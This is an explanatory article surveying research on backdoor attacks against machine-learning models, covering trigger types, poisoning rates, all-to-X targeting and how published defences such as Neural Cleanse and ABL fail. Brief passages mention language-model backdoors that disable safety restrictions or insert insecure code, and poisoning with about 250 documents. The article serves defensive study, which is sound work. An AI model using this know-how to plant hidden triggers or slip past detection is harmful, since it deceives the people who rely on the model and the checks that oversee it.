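# Attacker and Defender Asymmetry in Backdoor Attacks: The Choice of Trigger, Target and Impact

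## What a backdoor attack is, and what each side can choose

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is called the backdoor, or sometimes a trojan. Attackers have an opportunity because few people who deploy a model make every part of it themselves. They collect training images from the web, download trained models from public repositories, or pay someone else to do the training, and any of these suppliers may be malicious. The attacker knows the trigger, while the defender usually doesn't and often can't tell whether there is a backdoor at all. The attacker therefore starts with an advantage, and its size depends on what each side can choose.

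A developer wants to train a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including birds, dogs and trucks. CIFAR-10, the standard dataset for this, has 50,000 training pictures. An attacker adds a white square three pixels wide to one corner of 2,500 of them and changes their labels to "truck". The developer, unaware of this, trains a model on the whole set. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the square is the only feature of the altered pictures that reliably goes with "truck", so the model learns that rule along with the ordinary ones about wheels and feathers. It still classifies a photograph of a dog as "dog", but classifies the same photograph as "truck" if the square is added. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack of this kind, with the same square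 on 5% of the same dataset, in which the model assigned 97.4% of the pictures with the square to the attacker's class.

The idea dates from August 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described in *BadNets* a dishonest contractor who trains a network for a customer. Their first triggers were a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in the corner of a handwritten digit. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single pixel. The network missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. Its error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above an honestly trained network's, so a customer who tested it on clean pictures would find nothing wrong. They then tried traffic signs, and the network classified about 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square the size of a Post-it note was added. They also photographed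 a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In December of that year Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, managed with a much weaker attacker, one who slips a few pictures into the training data and sees neither the model nor the rest of the data. Their best-known method, which later papers call Blended, mixes a whole pattern $k$ (a Hello Kitty cartoon, in one case) into a picture $x$:

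$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the pattern faint. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data, where a person might inspect it, and a strong one in the attack. Chen and colleagues blended purple sunglasses into 57 face pictures at $\alpha = 0.2$, in a dataset of around 600,000. They then attacked with the glasses at full strength and succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also measured how often a wrong pattern set off the backdoor, aiming for zero.

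### The attacker's choices

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, have a compact notation for what the attacker decides. For a picture $x$ with true class $y$, the backdoored model $f$ satisfies

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(B(x)) = c(y)$$

where $B$ puts the trigger into the picture and $c$ picks the output that the attacker wants. On paper the two functions are independent: any trigger can go with any rule for the target.

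The white square is a patch, which replaces a few pixels. A blended trigger covers the whole picture faintly. A warp bends the picture slightly without adding anything to it, and people are bad at noticing this. In an inspection test by Nguyen and Tran, viewers misjudged 28% of the images when the trigger was a warp, and at most 7.7% for any of four older kinds of trigger.

An attacker can also use many everyday objects as triggers, though some work less well than others. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers wearing seven such objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. On one of their three face-recognition networks, with a quarter of the training data poisoned, six of the objects succeeded 98 to 100% of the time, while clip-on earrings succeeded only 69% of the time. The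 networks relied on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge.

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) compares several kinds of text trigger: an inserted sentence ("I watched this movie"), rare letter groups such as "cf" and "tq", a particular sentence structure, and Biblical style. A style trigger contains no telltale word. The attacker has a language model rewrite ordinary training texts in the chosen style, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) lists poetry, Shakespeare, informal writing and legal prose as possible styles.

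Most of these triggers are fixed, so the same square or sentence works on every input. Others are specific to each input. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe attacks in which a second network generates a new trigger for each image, and a trigger copied from one image does not work on another.

The attacker has just as much freedom in choosing the target rule $c$. In an all-to-one attack, $c(y)$ is the same class for every input, as with the trucks. In an all-to-X attack, the attacker divides the true classes into X groups and gives each group its own target. When X equals the number of classes, the attack is all-to-all, and the attacker usually maps each class to the next one in the list, so that birds become cats and cats become deer. An attacker can also restrict the backdoor to certain source classes by setting $c(y)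 = y$ for all the others. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) describes how to do this on traffic signs. Besides the mislabelled pictures, which made up 2% of the training data, the attacker adds "cover" pictures from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their correct labels. With cover pictures making up only 0.1% of the data, the trigger worked on 97% of pictures from the source class and on 12.1% of the rest.

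With ten classes, there are ten billion possible rules $c$, of which ten are all-to-one and exactly one is harmless. Most of the ten billion would be no use to anyone, but the defender doesn't know which ones are useful.

Impact is the harm that follows. For a classifier, this is a wrong label, which need not be a particular one. Gu and colleagues trained one traffic-sign network to output a random incorrect class whenever a sign carried the yellow square, and its accuracy on such signs fell to 1.3%. In object detection, the attacker may want a person or a car to vanish from the output. Language models allow a wider range of harms. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, traces the growth from simple misclassification to jailbreaks, in which the trigger switches off a model's safety restrictions, and to models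 that write code with security holes.

The attacker also chooses the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data to alter. A higher rate makes the backdoor stronger but easier to find. The rate needed depends on the attacker's other choices. At a rate of 0.2%, which is 100 pictures in the running example, Wang and colleagues measured 87.8% success for a single target class and 43.8% for ten. For large language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the rate. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

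The attacker's last choice is whether to mislabel the poisoned pictures. The truck attack is dirty-label, because anyone who looks at a poisoned picture sees a dog with the label "truck". Inspection can therefore catch some of them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) hid 100 poisoned pictures among 50,000, ranked them all with a classifier trained on 1,024 clean examples, and found about 20 of the 100 among the 300 most suspicious. A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the square only to real trucks, so that every label is correct. Adding the square alone usually works poorly, because the model can learn to recognise trucks without it. Even at 25% poisoning, Tsipras and colleagues got above 50% success for only one class. They then distorted the poisoned pictures slightly, which made the trucks harder to recognise and so made the model rely on the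 square.

According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often than attacks that change labels. The size of the target class also limits how much data the attacker can poison. Trucks make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a clean-label attacker targeting that class must alter half of all the trucks to poison 5% of the data.

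### The defender's choices

A defender can act at four points in a model's life, and each requires access to something different.

| Stage | What the defender does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Searches the training data for altered examples | The training data, often with extra models or known poisoned examples |
| During training | Changes the procedure so that the backdoor does not take hold | The training data and control of training |
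| After training | Tests the finished model for a backdoor, or edits its weights to remove one | The weights, usually with some clean examples |
| At run time | Checks or cleans each input as it arrives | The inputs and at least the model's outputs |

Which defences a defender can use depends on what they have access to. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot inspect training data that the supplier kept, and someone who rents a closed model can only send inputs and read outputs. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) calls the second case black-box access. White-box access means having the full weights and possibly the training data, while gray-box access is anything partial, such as some of the weights or a clean validation set. The paper's own defence needs only black-box access and works at run time, painting over regions of a picture and checking whether the prediction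 changes. The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires control of the training but no clean data. It attaches a small side branch that absorbs the backdoor, then discards the branch afterwards.

Most research assumes that the defender acts after the model is trained. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and classified nearly 60% of them as post-training, a category that includes run-time checks on inputs. A third of the defences act during training, and few act before it.

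The defender also chooses between detecting a backdoor and removing it. Detection determines whether a dataset, a model or a single input has been tampered with, and sometimes reconstructs the trigger. Removal repairs the model. A cautious defender can apply it to every incoming model, suspicious or not, in which case its effect on clean models matters too.

### Two scores, and why both are needed

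Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a single target class $t$, Tsipras and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[\,f(B(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\,]$$

The condition excludes pictures that already belong to the target class, since classifying a truck as "truck" is not a success for the attacker. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey omits this condition and counts all test pictures, so a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% instead of 0% on ten equally common classes. A reported ASR of 10% can therefore mean either that the backdoor is gone or that it still works one time in ten.

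Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. It reveals almost nothing about backdoors, as the digit experiments showed. A low ASR can also mislead, because breaking the model is one way to lower it. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every picture has an ASR of zero against the truck attack, but a clean accuracy of only 10%. When Abad and colleagues ran published defences on ImageNet-1K, a large dataset with a thousand classes, all but one either left the ASR high or brought clean accuracy close to zero. Yet among the AI conference papers they surveyed, about 65% report ASR and only 48% report clean accuracy. Among the security conference papers, about 80% report ASR and only 39% report clean accuracy.

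Even the two together can mislead. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) applied eight defences from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, to models with a BadNets backdoor and to twins trained the same way but with too few poisoned pictures to plant one. Seven of the defences lowered the twins' accuracy too, by between 0.13 points (plain fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU), and the eighth left the twins unusable. Some of the accuracy loss that a paper attributes to removing a backdoor would therefore occur even if the model had no backdoor.

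### The asymmetry as a minimax problem

Call the set of trigger, target and impact combinations that a defence is meant to withstand its threat range, $R$. The defender commits to a defence $d$ without knowing which attack $a$ in $R$ will come. The attacker needs only one that works. If the defender wants a guarantee, the sensible measure of $d$ is the highest ASR that any attack in the range can reach against it, and the defender's problem is

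$$\min_{d}\ \max_{a \in R}\ \mathrm{ASR}(d, a)$$

with some floor under clean accuracy, so that destroying the model does not count as a solution. An invented example shows how far this can depart from an average.

| ASR left after the defence (invented figures) | White square | Blended image | Warp | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 2% | 5% | 90% | 32.3% | 90% |
| Defence B | 35% | 40% | 38% | 37.7% | 40% |

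Defence A has the better average and nearly solves two of the three attacks, while Defence B is mediocre against all three. B is still much better by the minimax measure, because an attacker who knows that A is in place will use a warp. Researchers call someone who designs the attack around the defence an adaptive attacker, and only about 58% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' survey take one into account.

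A can still be the better choice if attackers don't adapt. If a share $p$ of them use warps and the rest divide evenly between the other two triggers, A leaves an average ASR of $3.5 + 86.5p$ per cent and B leaves $37.5 + 0.5p$ per cent, so A is better until warps exceed about 40% of attacks. The choice depends on whether the attacker picks a trigger at random or looks for the one the defense handles worst. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) separates these cases in a formal game, with one kind of guarantee for whatever function the adversary chooses and another for a function drawn at random.

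The answer also depends on which attacks $R$ includes. Without warps, A's worst case is 5% and B has no advantage. If $R$ gains a fourth attack that B hasn't been tested against, B's worst case might rise from 40% to 95%. Adding attacks can raise the worst case but never lower it, so the maximum over the attacks tested is only a lower bound on the true worst case. Most papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues test between one and five attacks, and BadNets and Blended are still the most common.

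## Why every defence must assume something about the attack

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no defence can withstand every possible attack, because a planted trigger is the same kind of thing as the ordinary features that a model learns from. If they are right, a defender who worries about untested attacks cannot guard against them all by widening the threat range $R$ to include every possible attack.

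In their definition of an attack, the attacker sees a clean training set $S$ and has a budget $\alpha$, a cap on the poisoning rate that is typically around 1%. The attacker chooses a subset $S_P$ with $|S_P| \le \alpha|S|$ and a trigger function $\tau$, which takes an example (a picture together with its label) and returns an altered one. The altered examples $P = \tau(S_P)$ replace the originals, and the developer trains on the resulting set. The definition puts no limit on the form of $\tau$.

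### Triggers and natural features

A classifier learns any pattern that helps to predict the labels. In the truck example, wheels and the white square both predict "truck". The square does so because an attacker put it there, but the training set contains only pictures and labels, with no record of why they go together. To flag the square but not the wheels, a defender has to make an assumption about the data, for instance that photographs rarely have a perfect white square in the corner. An attacker who knows about that assumption can choose a trigger that photographs do contain.

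Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. A picture of a cat in a hat is unusual but correctly labelled, so it's hard to see why a detector should flag it.

The other example involves no poisoning. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to another picture can make an ordinary model output that class. Deer antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. An attacker can use the ball the same way as the white square, although nobody planted it as a trigger. This complicates testing detectors on clean models.

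Many defences borrow from robust statistics, where the altered examples are outliers in data from a known distribution. Its guarantees depend on knowing the distribution's shape, and nobody has a comparable description of the distribution of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues reviewed the existing defences and identified an assumption behind each family and a way it can fail.

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption fails |
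|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters inside the trained network | The attacker designs the poison to mix the two |
| The trigger is small, or has some other known structure | The attacker uses a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Some clean-label attacks do improve it |
| Every feature that the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can alter | Real datasets have useful but rare features, so the guarantee covers only a few poisoned examples |

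### How much the argument rules out

The argument rules out defences that make no assumptions, but not defences that work against many attacks. A theorem in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference. The detector has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any real defender would have. The attacker may draw poisoned examples from any distribution that differs enough from the clean one. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than random guessing. If the number is finite, the training set the detector needs grows with the square root of that number. For pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, a 10% error rate requires at least $10^{3697}$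 training examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the bound is about ten.

The number for CIFAR-10 comes from cases very unlike photographs of birds and trucks. In one such case, every possible arrangement of pixels is equally likely, so almost every picture is noise, and the attacker draws poison only from a secret one-thousandth of the arrangements. Each poisoned picture is then normal, and no realistic dataset would contain the same picture twice, so the defender has no way to detect the secret subset. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all imaginable clean datasets and all attacks, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios.

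*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves, for a simple case, that a defence must assume something about the attack. In this case, a linear classifier separates two classes with a gap between them, and the trigger can move an example no further than the width of that gap. A mislabelled example then stays too close to its true class. Given enough poisoned examples, no classifier that must keep the gap can fit the whole training set, and this failure reveals the attack. Without the limit on the trigger, a direction chosen at random will usually work as a trigger if the inputs have many more dimensions than the clean data use.

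The confusion that Khaddaj and colleagues describe also occurs in real data. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied methods that help a model with rare groups by finding hard-to-learn training examples and giving them extra weight. On a dataset of birds, one such method picked out 94.6% of the rarest genuine group (water birds photographed on land) and 98.5% of the poisoned pictures, but only 5.0% of the common groups. On a dataset of faces, the extra weight raised the attack success rate from 0.3% to 97.7%. A defence that deletes outliers stopped the attack on the faces, but it also removed genuine rare examples. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers shielded rare examples from deletion.

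They also prove a theorem, which I'd expect readers to take as stronger support than it is.

Under its assumptions, poisoned examples are harder to learn than rare genuine ones, so a cut-off that catches the rare ones also catches the poison. But a defender who wants to catch only the poison could use this difference in difficulty to separate the two.

The attacker's secret also has limits. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a defender who has the model's weights and a collection of inputs, each marked as containing the trigger or not. Training turned the attacker's labelled examples into a working trigger rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the model through poisoned labels. The proof doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into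 the weights. The defender must first get the marked examples, perhaps from an attack that has already happened, so the result helps once somebody has noticed the backdoor but doesn't make it easier to notice.

### The strongest-feature assumption

A defender has to assume something about the attack, so Khaddaj and colleagues look for an assumption that attackers can't break without weakening their attack. They assume the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data.

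A feature $\phi$ here is any yes-or-no property of a picture, and its support $\Phi$ is the set of training examples that have it. To measure strength, they use the margin, which is the model's score for an example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with the feature when the model has trained on exactly $k$ other examples with it. The strength is the effect of adding one more:

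$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare breed of dog is a strong feature because each extra picture helps the model recognise the breed, while sky is a weak one. The formal assumption is that, at a chosen $k$, the trigger is stronger by some fixed amount than every other feature with the same number of supporting examples.

They justify this by the attack's success. On triggered inputs, the model must do badly when trained with no poisoned examples and well when trained with all $p$, so adding an example must make a large difference somewhere in between. If the total gain in margin is $G$, adding at least one of the examples must contribute $G/p$ or more. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the large gain could come at any number of poisoned examples between 0 and $p$ while the algorithm measures strength at only one, and because $G/p$ shrinks as the attacker adds poison.

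They also argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to prefer the planted one. This is reasonable if the aim is to find whatever an attacker could exploit, but it doesn't help a defender who deletes pictures of tennis balls and leaves a working backdoor in place.

Computing the strength of a trigger directly would require knowing the trigger. The algorithm gets round this with datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a model's behaviour from the contents of its training set. Khaddaj and colleagues train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. For each example $z$ they fit a weight $w_z[i]$ to every training example $i$, which estimates how much including $i$ raises the margin on $z$. With $n$ training examples, the strength of a feature with support $\Phi$ of size $p$ is then approximately

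$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi} w_z[i]\;-\;\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi} w_z[i]\right)$$

The score is how much the members of a group help one another, minus how much everything else helps them. Poisoned examples help one another a great deal. If the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a wide enough gap, and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the highest-scoring group of size $p$ is exactly the poisoned set.

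Finding that group exactly is impractical, and the defender doesn't know $p$, so the algorithm tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random groups and keeps swapping members for non-members while the score improves. It then removes the 10% of training examples that appear most often in the resulting groups, giving more weight to the small groups, and the defender retrains on the rest.

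### What the experiments found

The tests used CIFAR-10 and eight attacks. Some triggers were small dark patterns in the corner. Others were sets of three patterns, with one added to each poisoned picture and all three added to each attacked picture. Two of the clean-label attacks used the distortion from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, and two did not. The baselines included Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers inside the network, and Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

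| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR with no defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
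| Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new defence never leaves an ASR above 3.6%, so it is the best of these by the minimax measure. But ISPL has a lower ASR in six of the eight rows and reduces clean accuracy by less than one point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the new defence. The case for the strongest-feature assumption depends on the last two rows, where ISPL's own assumption seems to fail. All eight attacks used small artificial patterns, not the hats that motivated the paper.

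The second row needed two corrections. With half of the 2,500 poisoned pictures in the training set, the model had already learned the trigger so well that adding another poisoned picture made almost no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Strength then ranked a poisoned example above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Khaddaj and colleagues retrained on random 30% subsets, the figure rose to 99.3%. They also removed 20% of the data instead of 10%. They could make both corrections because they knew which pictures they had poisoned, which a defender would not know.

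The method also requires a lot of computation. Each experiment took about a day on 16 graphics processors, even with a small network that trains in 40 seconds. *Delta-Influence* (2024) says that attribution by repeated retraining requires a prohibitive amount of computation even for moderately large models. It instead uses influence functions, which estimate each training example's effect without retraining but are often less reliable.

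### What it costs to break the assumption

As the second row shows, an attacker can hide a trigger's strength by poisoning a larger share of the data, without making the attack less successful. A defender can respond by using smaller subsets.

An attacker can also reduce the influence of each poisoned example. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, put weakened triggers in the training data, left many of the triggered pictures correctly labelled, and used the full trigger only in the attack. They designed these changes to defeat defences that look for separate clusters. They did not test the strongest-feature method, but the same changes should lower a trigger's strength. For a blended trigger, the success rate fell from 89.0% to 76.5%, and to 56.5% when they tripled the number of correctly labelled triggered pictures. Their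 patch version still succeeded 97.5% of the time, so the loss of success can be small. The attack became easier to detect at around 1,000 mislabelled pictures.

Splitting the poison among several triggers may take the attacker even less effort. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions find poisoned examples well when there is one trigger, but much less well as the number of trigger types grows. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of examples, held up better. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough under certain conditions. The score above could not pick out that example, because there would be no other poisoned examples to reinforce it, but an ordinary outlier filter might.

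*BackWeak* (2025) plants backdoors with weak triggers in a model from which a second model learns. In this setting, the backdoors evade a detector that looks for unusually stable predictions, but fine-tuning on clean data tends to remove them.

Which attack is strongest also depends on what the defender measures. *BAN* (2024) found that backdoor features inside the network are less prominent for BadNets and Blended than for more advanced attacks such as WaNet. A defence that relies on prominence can therefore miss BadNets, the oldest attack, even though Khaddaj and colleagues' method, which measures the effect of training examples, handles such patch triggers well. Abbasi and colleagues report that defences which look for low-level anomalies often fail when the triggers are everyday objects, and that defences designed for such triggers typically need something extra, such as control of training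 or prior knowledge of what the images mean.

Newer defences assume less, but they still assume something. *SCR* (2026) doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate or whether there is any poison, but it does assume that the attacker has a single target and that the defender has a small set of clean, labelled pictures. An attacker can get round the first assumption by relabelling the poison, although this makes the attack less successful when the poisoning rate is low. The attacker can do nothing about the second without access to the clean set. Evaluating any defence therefore means identifying which property of the attack it relies on and whether the attacker can easily change that property.

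## When the attacker spreads the targets over several classes

Many defences assume that the attacker sends every triggered input to one class. An all-to-X attack breaks this assumption by using one trigger for several targets. Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps the attacker. They kept the white square, the CIFAR-10 pictures, the 5% poisoning rate and the network (ResNet-18, a standard image classifier), and raised the number of target classes, X, from one to ten. They ran each setting five times against six published defences. They also changed how they assigned the true classes to targets. With two, five or eight targets they did this at random, and with ten they sent each class to the next one in the list.

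### What the six defences assume

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) inspects a finished model and treats a backdoor as a shortcut into the target class. If adding a small square makes the model classify any picture as a truck, then the smallest change that does this for every picture is no bigger than the square. Making the model classify every picture as a frog takes a much bigger change if there is no backdoor for that class. The defender therefore searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every picture to it.

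A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and sets how far the pattern covers the picture $x$:

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For a suspected target $t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean pictures. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model outputs $t$, and $|m|$, the sum of the mask's values, is the size of the trigger. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the pattern worked on more than 99% of the pictures.

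The search gives one trigger size per class, and an outlier test then looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. If $M$ is the median size and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from $M$, a class with trigger size $s$ has the anomaly index

$$\frac{|s - M|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2. To repair a flagged model, the defender stamps the recovered trigger on clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model a little more. For the outlier test, Wang, Yao and colleagues explicitly assume that most labels have no backdoor, because an attacker who planted many in one model would risk detection.

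Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) works during training. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on data poisoned by nine attacks, and in every case the loss fell faster on the poisoned pictures than on the clean ones, since a trigger such as a square is easier to recognise than a dog. In the first stage of ABL, training pushes an example's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. Poisoned pictures tend to drop below this level anyway, and the defender sets aside the 1% of the data with the lowest loss. In the second stage, training continues as usual on the rest but raises the loss on the pictures set aside, so that the model unlearns the link between the trigger and its label. This stage also relies on the assumption that the backdoor leads to one particular class.

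*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) describes a defence (V&B) that uses two networks. The defender trains the first, the victim, on suspicious pictures so that it becomes thoroughly backdoored, and uses the entropy (uncertainty) of its predictions to separate poisoned pictures from clean ones. The second network, the beneficiary, trains on the pictures that look clean and then on the suspicious ones with their labels removed. The beneficiary generates new labels for the suspicious pictures, and the defender uses the victim's strong response to the trigger to suppress the target class in those labels. Wang and colleagues group V&B with ABL as defences that depend on the model learning poisoned pictures early.

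Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that contribute little to normal classification, assuming that the backdoor mostly uses neurons that normal classification doesn't. In this experiment, it removed 20% of the channels in the network's second layer, using 10,000 clean pictures that Wang and colleagues had set aside.

The last two defences examine single inputs. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values of a picture, and IBD amplifies the parameters of the network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it. The prediction usually changes for a clean picture but tends to stay the same for a triggered one, because the model has overfitted to the trigger. Neither method repairs a model, so Wang and colleagues used each one to pick out 1% of the training pictures and then applied the unlearning step from ABL. Their figures for these two defences therefore measure how well the combined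 repair works, and don't show how many triggered inputs the detector would catch at run time.

### Results for one to ten targets

The table gives the average ASR, in per cent, that was left after each defence.

| Target classes | No defence | Neural Cleanse | ABL | V&B | Fine-Pruning | SCALE-UP | IBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 4.6 | 79.3 | 46.6 | 5.9 |
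| 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 71.5 | 53.9 | 43.0 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 51.6 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 5.8 | 73.3 | 72.5 |

All six defences work against one target. Adding a second target almost completely defeats Neural Cleanse, ABL and Fine-Pruning, while V&B and IBD still work. By the time there are eight targets, V&B fails too. Of the 24 results with more than one target, 14 show an attack success rate above 70% and only three show one below 20%.

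Neural Cleanse fails because there is no longer one suspicious class to find. Suppose that the search on a ten-class model gives these trigger sizes, in pixels (the figures are invented):

| | Plane | Car | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target (truck) | 52 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 46 | 43 | 49 | 50 | 54 | 9 |
| Ten targets | 52 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 46 | 43 | 49 | 50 | 54 | 45 |

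With one target, the search for "truck" finds the nine pixels of the white square. The median size is 46.5, and truck's anomaly index is 7.2, far above the threshold. With ten targets, the square still turns ships into trucks, but it turns birds into cats and dogs into frogs. A pattern that turns 99% of all pictures into trucks therefore can't rely on the square and is about as large as the pattern for any other class. The smallest trigger now belongs to "cat", with an index of only 1.2, so Neural Cleanse classifies the model as clean. Wang and colleagues also found that the target class stood out in their trained models when X was 1, but that the ten sizes were similar for every larger X. Two targets are enough to avoid detection because the square then turns only some of the classes into any one target, well short of 99% of pictures.

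ABL fails for a related reason. With one target, the model only needs to notice the square, but with ten it must also recognise the dog before it can output "frog", so it can't learn the poisoned pictures much sooner than the ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned pictures dropped rapidly in early training only with one target. With ten, it was higher than the loss on clean pictures, so ABL sets aside the wrong pictures. The extra step also seems to reduce the overfitting to the trigger that SCALE-UP and IBD rely on. When Wang and colleagues amplified the batch-normalisation parameters, predictions for triggered pictures stayed stable only with one target.

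Wang and colleagues' explanation for Fine-Pruning fits their own results less well. They argue that a model with several targets uses its ordinary neurons to recognise the true class, so pruning cannot separate the backdoor from normal classification. If so, Fine-Pruning should fail at every X above 1, but it left only 5.8% at X = 10. The different rule for assigning targets might matter. Pruning might also have damaged the model's ordinary recognition, which an attack with ten targets needs. They report no clean accuracy for the repaired models, so it's hard to tell.

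The results also vary widely between runs. IBD's average of 43.0% at five targets has a standard deviation of 35.6 points over the five runs, so it must have removed most of the backdoor in some runs and little of it in others.

By the minimax measure, IBD is the best of the six defences, with a worst result of 72.5%. A defender who knew the number of targets, X, could choose the best defence for each value and would face at most 47.1%, at eight targets. On these averages, not knowing X raises the defender's worst case by about 25 percentage points. Most of the damage from multiple targets would remain even if the defender knew X, because a defender who could count on a single target would face only 0.6%.

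### What the attacker gives up

Spreading the targets also weakens the attack. At 5% poisoning with no defence, ASR falls from 97.4% for one target to 86.7% for ten. Much of this loss is probably unavoidable, because the model has to recognise the true class first, and a clean model in these experiments was right only 91.7% of the time.

The loss is larger when the attacker can poison only a few pictures. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, going from one target to five lowers the ASR from 87.8% to 50.7%, and going to ten lowers it to 43.8%. A hundred poisoned pictures are enough for the model to learn one rule fairly well, but with ten targets there are only about ten pictures for each rule. A better assignment of classes to targets recovers part of the loss, on average 6.7 points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on a dataset with 100 classes and 14.1 on one with 200.

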